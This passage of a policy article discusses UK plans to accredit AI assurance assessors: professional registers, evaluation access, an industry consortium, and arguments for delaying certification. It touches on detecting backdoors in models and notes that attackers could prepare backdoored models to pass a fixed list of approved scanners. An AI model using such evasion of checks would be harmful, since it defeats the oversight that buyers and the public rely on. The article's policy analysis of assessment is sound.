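The ministry chose to begin with individuals. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) explains that making an occupation a profession usually involves training or certification, and can include codes of conduct, membership bodies and standard practices. But the ministry says it may be too early to set up a regulated professional body.

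Assessors told the government that companies often withhold necessary information for fear of exposing trade secrets. In the roadmap, the ministry plans to work out how much access different assessments require, from documents alone to full white-box access. The roadmap also mentions a pilot by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined of secure computing environments in which outsiders can evaluate a model. A separate £11 million fund is meant to pay for new assessment methods, which would help more with backdoors than a register of professionals would.

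A consortium has taken on much of this work. Its chair is BCS, a professional institute for computing, according to *One year on* (2026) by techUK, a trade body for technology companies. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals, which might bring it new members. BCS's *AI assurance* lists UKAS and BSI, which sells AI certification, as founding members too. The members' expertise is useful, but some of them might find it expensive to follow rules that would benefit buyers and patients.

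BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists a skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics among the consortium's planned outputs. A voluntary code gives a buyer little protection from an assessor who ignores it. Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, recommends that professional associations investigate complaints and remove members where appropriate. It also suggests that membership agreements could give associations access to information about clients, so they could check an assessor's work without waiting for the client's permission.

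### The case for waiting

The UK government's main argument against certifying assessment processes now is that the best methods are still emerging. A certificate might suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't, and could make it harder for firms to switch to better methods as they appear. Certification could also shut out small firms. In a 2021 survey, companies complained that certification under Common Criteria, an established scheme for the security of computer products, took six months to a year on average. Many had opted out because of the cost.

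The ministry objects that few suitable standards exist yet for firm-level accreditation. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. That should help a buyer find a competent auditor of management systems, but it won't show whether the auditor can find a backdoor.

These arguments are strong for backdoor detection. Any fixed list of approved scanners would soon be out of date, and attackers could prepare their models to pass the listed scanners. An accredited assessor that used only those scanners might mislead buyers more than an unaccredited one, because buyers would trust it more.

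The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

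But buyers already rely on assessors that nobody checks, and waiting would prolong that. A limited form of accreditation could start now. An accreditation body could approve an assessor for one named test, such as running BAIT on language models up to a certain size, once the assessor had passed a blind audit. The approval would last a year, and the body would publish the audit's results.
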